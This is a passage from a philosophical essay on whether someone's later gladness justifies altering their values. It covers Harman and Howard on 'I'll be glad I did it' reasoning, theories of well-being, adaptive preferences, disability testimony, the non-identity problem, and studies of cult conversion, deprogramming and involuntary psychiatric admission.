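If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of him too, so the same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman agrees that this proves something is wrong with the reasoning, but she doesn't think this simpler explanation identifies the mistake. The girl can plainly make the wrong choice, even though people often say that you can't go wrong when you'll be glad either way.

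Choosing whichever option will produce the stronger gladness wouldn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off, but she would love him so much that she couldn't bear the thought of him not existing. If she prudently stops at four, she will be only mildly glad. Ana's 10 for the garden may similarly reflect her attachment to it more than its merits.

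Harman's examples show that the point of the probability calculation also holds when nobody has tampered with anyone. If parents are nearly certain to be glad of the child they have, then their gladness is about as common after bad decisions as after good ones, and we can't tell from it which kind they made. So an observer could accept that Ana is reasonable to be glad of the person she now is and still have no reason to think that the agent improved her life.

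The philosopher Richard Chappell, discussing Harman's argument before her paper appeared, suggested in *Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008) that such preferences are irrational and come from love. In his view, parents who admit that the alternative would have been better for everyone ought, strictly speaking, to prefer it, though he thinks we are fortunate to have the bias. In her paper, Harman answers this kind of objection by arguing that the preference is reasonable in itself, as a justified belief is, and not just useful to have. Chappell nonetheless agrees with her that Reflection for Desires is false, and he concludes that having no regrets doesn't show that a choice was right when it was made.

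Philosophers also disagree about what explains the shift in preference. According to abstracts collected in PhilArchive's *Citations of "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning*, Camil Golub attributes it to our attachments and the importance of our own life stories. Kieran Setiya, writing about procreation, denies that love or attachment explains it and appeals instead to the moral impact of the child's existence. On both views, people are glad because of something other than the wisdom of the original decision.

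Harman thinks future gladness about a choice is typically a good reason to think the choice is right. She was right to work on her paper, for example, because working was better, and that is also why she would be glad of it. But certain facts can defeat this reason, such as when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last of these almost certainly applies to Ana.

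### The dispute over deafness

Harman's claim that deafness is worse than hearing is controversial, as she acknowledges. She grants that deaf culture offers experiences with no equivalent in the hearing world, but she thinks they don't outweigh the possibilities that deafness closes off. She doesn't think parents should remove every trait that makes life harder. For example, she denies that parents should change a child's race or sexual orientation, if they could, to spare the child racism or homophobia. She suggests that deafness may differ because most of its burdens don't come from prejudice.

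In *Transforming Others* (2015), Dana Howard rejects the claim that deafness is worse than hearing. She argues that a life with some possibilities closed off needn't be worse than one with others open, and that many of the obstacles deaf people face come from how society accommodates them. As an example, she says that deafness was not a disability on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth. Deaf advocates also object that doctors often judge an implant's success by spoken language rather than by whether the child has full access to any language, including sign.

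Howard nevertheless agrees with Harman that the parents' reasoning is bad. She thinks they may be right to refuse the implant, but their future gladness doesn't show that they are. She says the same of parents who choose the implant because they expect to be glad they did. Harman's rejection of Reflection for Desires doesn't depend on deafness being worse either. The implant case is a counterexample to the principle as long as parents aren't required to prefer leaving a baby deaf, and the teenager is a separate counterexample.

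Howard notes that an implant doesn't make a deaf person fully hearing, but she believes her argument would hold even if some procedure did. Medicine has moved closer to such a procedure for one inherited form of deafness. Live Science's *A landmark moment for the field* reported in April 2026 that US regulators had approved a gene therapy for children and adults with hearing loss caused by the OTOF gene. UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* reports that 42% of trial participants achieved normal hearing with longer follow-up. A better treatment makes a child more likely to gain hearing, but the two philosophers disagree about how much that gain is worth.

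### The clown's father

Howard focuses mainly on decisions made for other people, where the reasoning becomes "you'll be glad I did it". Her clearest example comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and that some people would now disapprove of that sort of thing. He spoke of his father with gratitude.

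The father could have predicted this, since Howard imagines that the man's own father had done the same to him and that he was glad of it. That obviously doesn't mean he was permitted to break his son's legs. Howard explains that the father considered the boy's attitude in only one possible future. He also needed to ask how his son would feel if he left the boy's legs alone.

If the father leaves his son's legs alone, the son will presumably be glad of that too. To decide between the two futures, Howard asks whether the son's gladness in either one might be an adaptive preference. The father must admit that broken legs will leave his son with fewer careers to choose from, even if he thinks clowning is the best of them. So he can't tell whether the gladness of a son with broken legs will reflect the value of clowning or just be a way of coping with what he has lost. He has no such reason to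 distrust the gladness of a son with healthy legs. Howard concludes that leaving the boy alone is the justified choice, and her argument doesn't require the father to agree that a comical walk is bad.

The comparison is less helpful to Stevie's parents. Howard thinks they can reasonably deny that refusing the implant significantly reduces his options. In that case Stevie will reasonably be glad whichever choice they make, so they will have to decide on other grounds. Later approval supports an act most clearly when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted its omission. Howard deliberately does not ask which future self would be gladder, because the decision shapes what each will value.

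Howard is therefore more suspicious of predicted gladness than Harman, who treats it as a good reason unless something defeats it. Howard thinks it is never enough on its own, even when the choice won't transform anyone. If you could spend the evening working on a paper or seeing an old friend, you might be glad of either, so predicting that you'd be glad of one doesn't show that it's the better choice. But Howard also thinks Harman's exceptions exclude too much. Parents often have to make decisions that will shape a child's values, and the child's future attitudes can still help them decide if they also consider the alternatives.

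### An agent that can make every future self glad

Howard's method gives a sensible answer in Ana's original case. She will be glad of the agent's choice whether it alters her and puts her in the garden or leaves her alone. But the garden has no way out, so the agent has the same problem as the clown's father. Her gladness there might only be an adjustment to confinement, while there is no comparable reason to doubt her gladness outside.

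A more careful agent could avoid this difficulty by building a gate and removing Ana's wish to use it. Ana would then have every option she had before, so her contentment wouldn't look like an adjustment to having fewer. She would be glad in either future, so the comparison would be inconclusive, as it was for Stevie. Her predicted thanks wouldn't support the change, but the comparison wouldn't count against it either.

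The agent could also change how Ana would feel if it kept her out of the garden. Suppose it gives her an intense longing for the garden before considering whether to let her in. She will be glad if it lets her in and will regret it if it doesn't, which is the pattern that Howard says can justify an act. The only remaining obstacle is Howard's requirement that both attitudes be reasonable.

Howard discusses what makes such an attitude reasonable using an example from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief. Rawls thought the patient's later endorsement was irrelevant. Howard agrees that the endorsement adds little if the treatment simply implanted it. But all our values have causes, and she thinks the endorsement may count if it rests on values that developed over time and that the patient can defend. A sufficiently skilled agent could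 meet that condition too, by giving Ana values that mature slowly and plenty of arguments for them.

The obvious remedy is to include in the comparison a future in which the agent never alters Ana. In that future she doesn't long for the garden and won't regret missing it, so the agent can't use her regret as a justification. But we can't always prefer the unaltered future. A child who never went to school might grow up content and be glad that nobody made him go, and most of us would still send him. Bernard Williams's critical theory principle would discount Ana's approval because the agent's power produced it, but it might also discount former pupils' approval of their schooling.

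## Is the altered person better off if satisfied?

Even if Ana's thanks neither authorised the change nor proved that it was good, she still wakes up every morning in a garden she loves. That might be enough to make her better off, depending on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and philosophers still use his classification. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists think it is the life that best fulfils her desires. Objective-list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, points out that these theories agree about most actual people, who tend to want and enjoy the things on the usual lists. They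 can disagree sharply about Ana because an agent chose what she would want.

### Making the garden pleasant

For a hedonist, the garden is better for Ana if her days there are more enjoyable than her days outside would have been. Her ratings aren't enough to establish this, because she could admire the garden and still be bored in it. How the agent brought about her enjoyment matters only if the method spoils it.

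Parfit thought that pleasures have no single feeling in common. Quenching a thirst feels nothing like reading a tragedy, but on his view both are pleasures because we want the experience while we are having it. He took a similar view of pain, partly because people on certain drugs report that a sensation hasn't changed but they no longer mind it. If he is right, the agent could make the garden pleasant for Ana without changing the garden, by making her want the experiences it already gives her.

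On this version of hedonism, a less cheerful experience can be better for someone if they prefer it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric, so the torment was better for him. But if someone had altered Freud to prefer euphoria, then euphoria would have become better for him.

### Judging each life by the desires within it

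A desire theorist comparing two lives that would give a person different desires has to decide which desires to use. Parfit's example is an evening he could spend reading *King Lear* or at a party. He stays at home and never regrets it, but if he had gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either. If we always used the desires he actually ends up with, whichever evening he chose would count as the better one. So Parfit judged each evening by the preferences he would have during it. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives him the better evening.

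When we judge each of Ana's possible lives in this way, the garden scores 10 and the open life scores 8. If we used only her actual desires, the garden would be worse for her than the open life if the agent left her alone but better if it altered her, so the agent could make the alteration beneficial just by carrying it out.

Heathwood accepts Parfit's approach even in a case very like Ana's. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, and you can never go back. He also offers a "complacency pill" that will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. Your old life is decent but leaves many desires unfulfilled, while the new one would fulfil far more of the desires you would come to have. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you, but he says he wouldn't take it himself. He doesn't consider refusing irrational,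 because a person needn't always aim at what would benefit him most, but he leaves open what makes the refusal rational.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, describes a pill that replaces what a man cares about but leaves his beliefs accurate. He is not deceived, unlike someone in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which feeds people a convincing illusion of the life they want. If subjective well-being is all that matters, and more of it is always better for him, taking the pill is best for him.

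Some desire theorists also count desires that a person no longer has. On their view, Ana's old wish to live in the open counts against the garden. But unless they give that wish special status, the agent can outweigh it by making her new desires strong enough.

### The morning injection

If satisfied desires make a life better, someone could apparently benefit people by giving them new desires and then satisfying them. Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and the injection itself is neither pleasant nor painful. He gives you plenty of the drug, and your life is otherwise unchanged.

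Suppose a theory adds up all your satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. Suppose also that each day your morning desire for the drug has a strength of 9 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Over a year, you gain 365 × 9 = 3,285 points and lose 365 × 2 = 730, so the theory implies that the addiction leaves you 2,555 points better off. Parfit found it implausible that the addiction benefits you at all.

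Parfit considered ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in great pain wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, since a sensation she didn't mind wouldn't be painful. Under this rule, great pain couldn't be bad for her. Parfit thought it simpler to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, if you became one, to be cured. You took each morning's desire for the drug into account when you formed these preferences, so the theory doesn't need to count it again.

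This solution works because the drug doesn't change what you think of addiction, so you would prefer not to be addicted whichever life you led. Now suppose Parfit adds an ingredient that makes you believe a life of morning injections is the best life there is. You would prefer to avoid addiction if he left you alone, but to be an addict if he injected you. We could go by whichever preference is stronger, as Parfit did with the two evenings, but whoever gives the injection controls the strength of the second preference.

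The agent has done the same to Ana, who now prefers a whole life in the garden as well as each hour she spends there. Parfit suggested using the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, but Ana already knows those facts.

Heathwood doubts that the original drug case was ever a good objection. He finds it hard to imagine that someone could strongly want an injection, know she was getting it, still want it as it happened and yet feel no pleasure. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if she wants it while having it. And if the injections are pleasant, harmless and always available, the supposed addiction looks much like a fondness for morning coffee. If you would still rather be without the addiction, Heathwood compares you to someone whose severe religious upbringing left him averse to innocent pleasures. Losing the aversion would be best, but if you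 can't, you might as well enjoy the pleasure.

Some philosophers writing about population hold that it is good to make people happy but not to create happy people. A critic of created desires could similarly argue that it is good to satisfy the desires people have but not to create desires in order to satisfy them. This rule would resolve the syringe case, but it would also imply that if a teacher gives a child a love of music, satisfying that love does not benefit the child. Most of us think that acquiring new interests is one of the main ways lives improve.

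### Things that are good for Ana anyway

Parfit suggests that an objective list might count being manipulated and being deprived of liberty among the things that are bad for us. Both have happened to Ana, so on such a list her life is worse in those respects however much she enjoys it. If the agent put a gate in the wall, she would get her liberty back, but the agent would still have manipulated her.

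Her life might still be better overall. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of beauty. A garden with a good library and a laboratory could provide plenty of all four. Whether these goods make up for the loss of liberty depends on how much each item counts, which we can't determine from a list alone.

The standard objection to these theories is that a person could have everything on the list and care about none of it. Parfit therefore suggested, without endorsing the idea, that what is good for people may be to have worthwhile things in their lives and to want those things strongly. Either one without the other might have little or no value.

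On this combined view, an agent can make a person better off by changing what she wants, but only if it makes her want something worthwhile. Parfit mentions John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. If the agent gave Ana that desire and she satisfied it, she would gain little. But if she already had children and interesting work and cared about neither, an agent that made her care could improve her life greatly, though it might still wrong her by doing so without asking.

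Even if an installed desire has no value of its own, a rescuer can't ignore it. Parfit argues in *Rationality and Reasons* that our desires never themselves give us reasons to fulfil them. The reasons come from other facts, such as that what we want is worth having, or that we would be distressed without it. So the rescuer could deny that Ana's wish to stay counts for anything in itself and still have a strong reason not to carry her out while she still has her new values, because she would be miserable.

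### Learning to want less

Most of the desires that worry philosophers of welfare arise without anyone designing them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster objected that the fox dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them, so we can't use his dislike to justify keeping them from him. The fox's dislike is an adaptive preference in its simplest form. Elster distinguished such preferences from those a person deliberately shapes, as a Stoic might by trying to want less.

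The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they no longer hope for much. A landless labourer may take great pleasure in small comforts, so a measure of welfare based on his satisfaction will miss most of what he lacks. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them to expect better, and then they became much less content. If satisfaction were all that mattered, the programme would have made them worse off, at least until the water improved.

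Nussbaum judges how well people are doing by a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and notes that many people have preferred to deny women much of what is on her list.

Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates two complaints about adaptive preferences. One is that they are a poor guide to what is good for the person who has them, and the other is that they are a poor guide to what a just policy would be. The second can be true of a preference even when the first is not. Ana's love of the garden could be an accurate guide to what is good for her now and still be a terrible basis for a law on what agents may do to people.

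According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that whatever is wrong with these preferences has some explanation other than adaptation. In the Indian village, for instance, we might say that the problem was the water and the lack of food, whether or not the women had got used to them.

One reason for the disagreement may be that the answer changes over time. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. For example, a girl's family might keep her out of school and bring her up to want only a husband and children. At twelve, she would have been better off with an education that gave her wider interests. By fifty, she has a family she adores and no curiosity about anything else, so a life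 of study would be worse for her than the one she has. Terlazzo thinks both judgements can be right on all the most widely defended theories of welfare.

The same can be said of Ana. With her present values, she is better off in the garden than outside it, but before the agent arrived she had better prospects than confinement. One of them was a different alteration. An agent that could make her rate the garden 10 could presumably have made her rate the open life 10 instead. She would then have been as satisfied as she is now and kept her freedom. So even if the garden did improve her life, the agent can't claim that she had to be shut in to get the improvement. (Whether her earlier or her later standpoint should take priority is a further question.)

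### Disabled people who say they are happy

People can also use the idea of adaptive preferences as an excuse for not listening. Many disabled people say that they are happy and wouldn't want to be otherwise, and are often told that they have merely got used to a bad situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who writes about physical disability, thinks such quick dismissals are unjust. Marsh (2019) sets out and criticises her arguments in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*.

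Barnes points out that common sense has a bad record on such matters. In the 1950s, most people thought it obvious that being gay was worse than being straight. A sceptic could have told a contented gay man that he had only adapted, and this would have sounded just as plausible as it does when said to a wheelchair user. Barnes also argues that on Nussbaum's conception of adaptive preferences, we can't call a disabled person's preference adaptive unless we already assume that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. But she doesn't think we have to believe everyone. Some kidnapping victims come to prefer having been kidnapped, and we may discount their testimony if we have independent grounds for thinking their psychological condition makes them unreliable.

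As with the kidnapping victims, we know that an agent altered Ana's judgement, and we would know it even if we had no opinion about gardens. Barnes's warning still applies, though. An outsider has good reason to distrust Ana's praise of the garden, but he can't infer from his own horror of it that she is secretly miserable.

Marsh thinks Barnes's arguments support some claims better than others. A man who has been blind from birth is in a good position to know whether he likes his life, but if he says he would have been no happier with sight, he is comparing it with a life he has never lived. Disabled people also disagree among themselves, and some people with brittle bones say they are happy overall but hate the condition. This variety is a reason to doubt sweeping claims about disability in either direction. It also suggests that disabled people are judging for themselves, since an agent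 like Ana's would not have tolerated such mixed feelings.

Marsh defends disabled people's testimony by arguing that everyone adapts. People without disabilities also get used to disappointment and illness, and most are biased towards optimism about their lives. Anyone who doubts a disabled person's happiness on these grounds should also doubt his own. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo likewise argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives.

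Someone can take people's happiness at face value without approving of what caused it. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes (2009) denies that her view of disability would make it permissible to cause a disability or to withhold medical treatment. Similarly, someone could accept that Ana is doing well and still want to stop the agent from altering her neighbours.

### People made to be content

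So far, we could compare the garden with Ana's earlier life. Suppose instead that an agent creates a woman, Bea, and designs her to love the garden. She has always rated it 10. The agent didn't override any of her wishes, because she had none before it made her.

It is hard to say what Bea could complain about. This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some choices determine who will exist as well as how well they will live. If the fourteen-year-old girl in Harman's example waits ten years to have a child, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she has now may get a poor start in life. But if his life is worth living, her decision isn't worse for him, because otherwise he would never have lived. It seems that she should wait, but we can't explain why by pointing to harm to him.

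Parfit describes a middle-aged man, born when his mother was fourteen, who wrote to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man admitted that his early years had been hard for both of them, but his life was now well worth living, and he was outraged by the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit thought the man could be right to value his life, but that it would still have been better if his mother had waited.

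To explain this, Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This gives the girl a reason to wait without implying that she wrongs her son if she doesn't. When we apply the principle to designed people, the result depends heavily on what we mean by "worse off". If satisfaction is the measure, Bea is about as well off as anyone can be, and the principle favours creating people like her over people like us. If liberty and achievement matter as well, it may favour creating people who are less satisfied but freer.

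Bea may still have a complaint about how the agent treats her once she exists. In "The Paradox of Future Individuals" (1982), Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept money to have a child who will become a rich man's slave. They wouldn't have had her otherwise, and her life will be worth living. But after she is born, the couple could still refuse to hand her over, and she would be better off if they did. Similarly, if Bea's creator locks the garden after making her, her existence can't depend on the lock. On an objective-list theory, the lock deprives her of liberty even if she never tries the gate. If her welfare consists only in getting what she wants, the lock doesn't make her worse off.

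The non-identity problem may not arise if the agent edited Bea rather than selecting her. If it chose her embryo from a thousand others because she would grow up to love gardens, she wouldn't exist without that choice. But suppose it altered the genes of a single embryo. On the common view that a person's identity depends on the egg and sperm she came from, Bea would have existed anyway, with different values. The agent may then have made her worse off than she would have been, as a mother can by drinking heavily during pregnancy. Bea would still have had no earlier preferences for the agent to violate, so her complaint would depend on whether life in the garden is worse for her.

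Ana's agent might try the same defence, claiming that it changed her so thoroughly that the woman in the garden is a new person, with no earlier self to betray. On some theories of personal identity, a sufficiently sudden and complete change of mind would create a new person, which is why Heathwood made the complacency pill work gradually. But if the agent is right, it ended Ana's life and gave the garden to someone else, so it didn't make Ana better off.

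## What people say after indoctrination, forced treatment and brain stimulation

Nobody has yet altered a person as thoroughly as the agent alters Ana. But researchers have questioned converts to religious sects, detained psychiatric patients, and people with electrodes in their brains, and in some of these studies they asked people how they now judged what had happened to them. The answers give a rough idea of how often people whose judgement has changed also approve of the change.

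### Prisoners of the Korean War

The American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, when he wrote about how the Chinese Communists changed people's opinions. During the Korean War, captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs, and after the armistice 21 American prisoners refused to go home. Many Americans concluded that the Chinese had discovered a technique for replacing a person's beliefs.

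The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had left the country after going through "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described interrogators who demanded one confession after another, cellmates who harangued the prisoner between sessions, and sudden kindness when the prisoner began to cooperate. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed American prisoners on their way home from Korea, called the process "coercive persuasion" and divided it into stages. Captors first undermine the prisoner's view of himself. They then offer him a new one, often through cellmates who already hold it, and reward him until it becomes stable.

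Neither man found a reliable method of conversion. Most prisoners had complied without being convinced, and they recanted once nobody could punish them for it. They resemble Ana in the variant where she praises the garden because the agent has threatened her. A few of Lifton's Westerners were closer to Ana in the original case, since they left prison still defending the people who had jailed them.

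Lifton could only interview people who had left China, which probably made approval look rarer than it was. A Chinese intellectual who was thoroughly satisfied with his reform had little reason to leave.

### From prison camps to weekend workshops

In the 1970s, many parents in the West came to believe that the same methods were being used on their children by groups that sociologists call new religious movements and newspapers call cults. The most notorious was the Unification Church of Sun Myung Moon, a Korean whose followers believed he was the Messiah. His followers, whom newspapers called Moonies, included well-educated young people who gave up promising careers to sell flowers in the street and agreed to marry strangers.

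The theory was about prisoners, but these groups seldom locked anyone up. According to Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, supporters of the theory replied that "psychological coercion" had replaced physical coercion and was more effective. The Cult Education Institute's *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* reports another objection, from the sociologist David Bromley. The groups had very different origins and leaders, and he found it hard to see how they had all discovered the same technique at almost the same time.

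The law professor Richard Delgado made the best-known legal case for intervention in *Religious Totalism* (1977). He argued that a recruit never has knowledge and capacity at the same time. When a friendly stranger invites her to dinner, she is able to refuse, but he conceals which group he belongs to and what membership involves. By the time she finds out, weeks of short sleep, constant company and group pressure have worn down her ability to refuse. So her consent is defective at every stage, even if nobody uses force. Delgado considered remedies ranging from making recruiters identify themselves to letting courts order a member's temporary removal.

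If Delgado was right, a convert's sincere approval of her new life would count for very little. His argument depends partly on how hard it was to refuse. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes how she tried to find out. The Unification Church gave her a list of its British members, and she interviewed people chosen from it at random, usually for eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, an online collection of British religious statistics, lists questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

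Barker then tracked more than a thousand people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, where the brainwashing supposedly took place. About 90% of them did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. She notes that an American psychologist who followed 104 potential converts at around the same time got very similar results.

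Suppose a thousand guests had come to the workshop. After two years, 40 of them would still be full-time members. A visitor who interviewed those 40 might hear nothing but gratitude and conclude that the workshop reliably produced it, because the other 960 had gone home or drifted away. All surveys of current members have this defect. *The "Moonies"* reports the results of a questionnaire given to 237 members of the Unification Church. They said they had been significantly more distressed before they converted, although they still scored below other people of their age and sex on general well-being. The improvement may have been real, but people whom the church had made more miserable were more likely to have left before the survey, and converts may also remember their old lives as worse than they were.

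Defenders of the brainwashing theory replied that nobody had said the technique worked on everyone. They thought it remarkable that a weekend could turn even 4% of the guests into full-time missionaries. Some sociologists came to think that the theory was better at explaining how sects kept members than how they recruited them. Critics also suspected that the London workshops were milder than the church's camp in California, where recruiters had a reputation for being more systematic.

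These replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them has to give up the claim that frightened the parents, that hardly anyone could resist the process or recover from it. Barker's figures weaken Delgado's complaint about capacity more than his complaint about knowledge. They are a strong reason not to assume that a member can't leave. They don't weaken the case for making recruiters say who they are, because a guest who goes home unconverted on Sunday may still have been misled into coming on Friday.

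Barker also reports that a large majority of the first cohort of children born into the church have since left it. The later consent of such children was a problem for Chwang, but most of this cohort eventually withheld it.

### Leaving freely and leaving by force

Parents who thought their children could never leave a movement without help sometimes hired a deprogrammer, whose fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars or pounds. He would kidnap the adult child and keep her locked up until she renounced the movement. If he succeeded, he could expect thanks, like the rescuer at Ana's garden wall.

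He didn't always succeed. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, published in 1979, reports interviews and psychological tests with 50 members and former members of various sects. One group had returned to their sect after deprogramming, a second were members who feared being deprogrammed, a third had left through deprogramming, and a fourth had left without it. The groups differed in how long they had been members and in how they viewed and resisted deprogramming. The researchers found no sign of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense, which made it harder to justify treating members as patients. All 50 had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, so they were not a typical sample. Barker adds that people who returned to a movement after a kidnapping were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

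Several sociologists asked whether former members of new religious movements judged their time there differently depending on how they had left. For *Post-Involvement Attitudes of Voluntary Defectors from Controversial New Religious Movements*, Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had left voluntarily. Two-thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed a hundred former members of the Unification Church and found harsher opinions among those who had been in contact with the anti-cult movement, often through deprogramming or the rehabilitation that followed it. James R. Lewis (1986) found a similar pattern among 154 former members of several groups. Those who had been forcibly deprogrammed were the most likely to describe their past in the anti-cult movement's terms, and those who had left without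 any counselling were the least likely.

Whether former members say they were brainwashed tends to vary with how they left. Solomon's explanation was that the anti-cult movement gave them new people to compare their opinions with. A deprogrammer also tells his captive that the sect brainwashed her, and frees her when she agrees. Even if she comes to believe it sincerely, she learned it from someone who had complete control over her, and he accuses the sect of instilling beliefs in the same way.

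But the comparison doesn't prove that deprogramming causes the verdict, because researchers couldn't randomly assign sect members to be kidnapped and deprogrammed. Families may have paid for deprogramming mainly when a child was deeply involved or the group was especially harsh, and a former member with fond memories is unlikely to seek out an anti-cult group. Someone who leaves on her own has also usually been losing faith for months and can say that she changed her mind. Someone whom deprogrammers seized was still a believer when they took her, so if she now thinks her beliefs were absurd, brainwashing gives her a way to explain how she could have held them so recently.

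Surveys of former members also leave out people whose deprogramming failed, because they went back to the sect. This biases the results in favour of the deprogrammers, just as surveys of current members are biased in favour of the sect because they leave out people who left.

Barker describes a meeting at which four former sect members spoke at the invitation of FAIR, a British group that campaigned against sects. The audience, mostly relatives of converts, pressed them to explain how the movements had brainwashed them. The speakers said instead that the ideas and the members' enthusiasm had attracted them, and that after a while they had become disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman stood up and shouted that the audience didn't want to hear this, and several others agreed.

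People who left freely are probably the best witnesses in this dispute, since they approved of the movement as members and stopped approving without being confined. Most of Wright's interviewees neither endorsed nor disowned their years in the movement. Deprogrammed people can still report facts that other guests can confirm, such as whether the recruiters gave a false name or how many hours they let a newcomer sleep.

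### The thank-you theory

Psychiatrists legally detain people and treat many of them with drugs that act on mood and thought. If patients' later approval could justify this, it would justify a practice that affects a very large number of people. The psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed something close to this justification in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). He wanted the state to stop detaining patients simply because they were dangerous, and to detain them only when they had a serious, treatable illness that caused them great distress and led them to refuse treatment, and when a reasonable person would accept the treatment offered. He expected these patients to be grateful afterwards, so he called this the "thank you" theory.

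The first attempts to check this prediction had serious flaws. John Kane and colleagues (1983) interviewed 75 detained patients after admission. Before discharge, they reinterviewed 35 who had objected strongly, and found them more favourable to their commitment. But people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever has happened in between. Beck and Golowka interviewed 104 patients and questioned 60 of them again at discharge. Many who had expected little from the hospital said it had helped them, but the researchers had inadvertently been more likely to reinterview patients who had done well.

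William Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, used a larger sample and waited until the patients had gone home. They interviewed 433 people within two days of admission to a psychiatric hospital in Pennsylvania or Virginia. Of these, 293 had entered voluntarily and 140 had not. About a month after discharge, the researchers asked 270 of them again whether they had needed to be in hospital. Those who answered the question both times replied as follows:

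| At admission | Later said they had needed it | Later said they had not |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't need to be here" (64 patients) | 33 | 31 |
| "I need to be here" (198 patients) | 189 | 9 |

Of the patients who had first denied needing hospital, 52% (33 people) changed their minds, compared with 5% (9 people) of those who had accepted it. If their answers had just been unstable, roughly as many people should have changed their minds in each direction. The share who thought they had needed hospital rose from 76% to 85%.

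This result supports Stone less when we look only at the patients whom doctors had forced into hospital. Many of those who saw no need for hospital had gone in voluntarily anyway, perhaps to please a relative, and they were more likely to decide later that they had needed it. Among the involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it a month after going home. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (20 of 45, compared with 13 of the 18 who hadn't).

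Even the patients who changed their minds showed little sign of gratitude. As a group, the patients reported as much coercion at the second interview as at the first, thought the process no fairer, and felt no better about it. Gardner and colleagues compare this with the ordeals many people suffer because of someone unjust or insensitive. They suggest that we may believe we came out of such an ordeal stronger without being grateful to the person responsible.

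The patients' lack of gratitude makes their change of opinion more credible. Many of them revised one belief but kept their complaints. If treatment had only improved their mood, or if they had been trying to please the interviewer, they would probably have looked back more kindly on everything.

The researchers could not find every patient for a second interview. Roughly a hundred had denied needing hospital at the first interview, and about 40 of them are missing from the table. The true proportion who changed their minds was about a third if none of the missing patients did, and about 70% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, because the patients who were interviewed again resembled the others in age, diagnosis and first answer. Some patients may also have been unsure from the start and overstated their objections while other people were pushing them into hospital.

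In later studies, the share of involuntary patients who came to approve of their admission or treatment varied widely. *Outcomes of Involuntary Hospital Admission*, a review by Christina Katsakou and Stefan Priebe (2006), found that between 33% and 81% of patients later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial, depending on the study. Priebe and colleagues (2009) followed involuntary patients in England for a year, after which 40% thought the original admission justified. In Priebe's 2010 study of 11 European countries, the proportion who thought the admission had been right ranged from 39% to 71% after one month, and from 46% to 86% after three. Katsakou and Priebe (2007) reviewed studies that let patients describe the experience in their own words. Some said they felt cared for, and others said they had no say in what happened to them.

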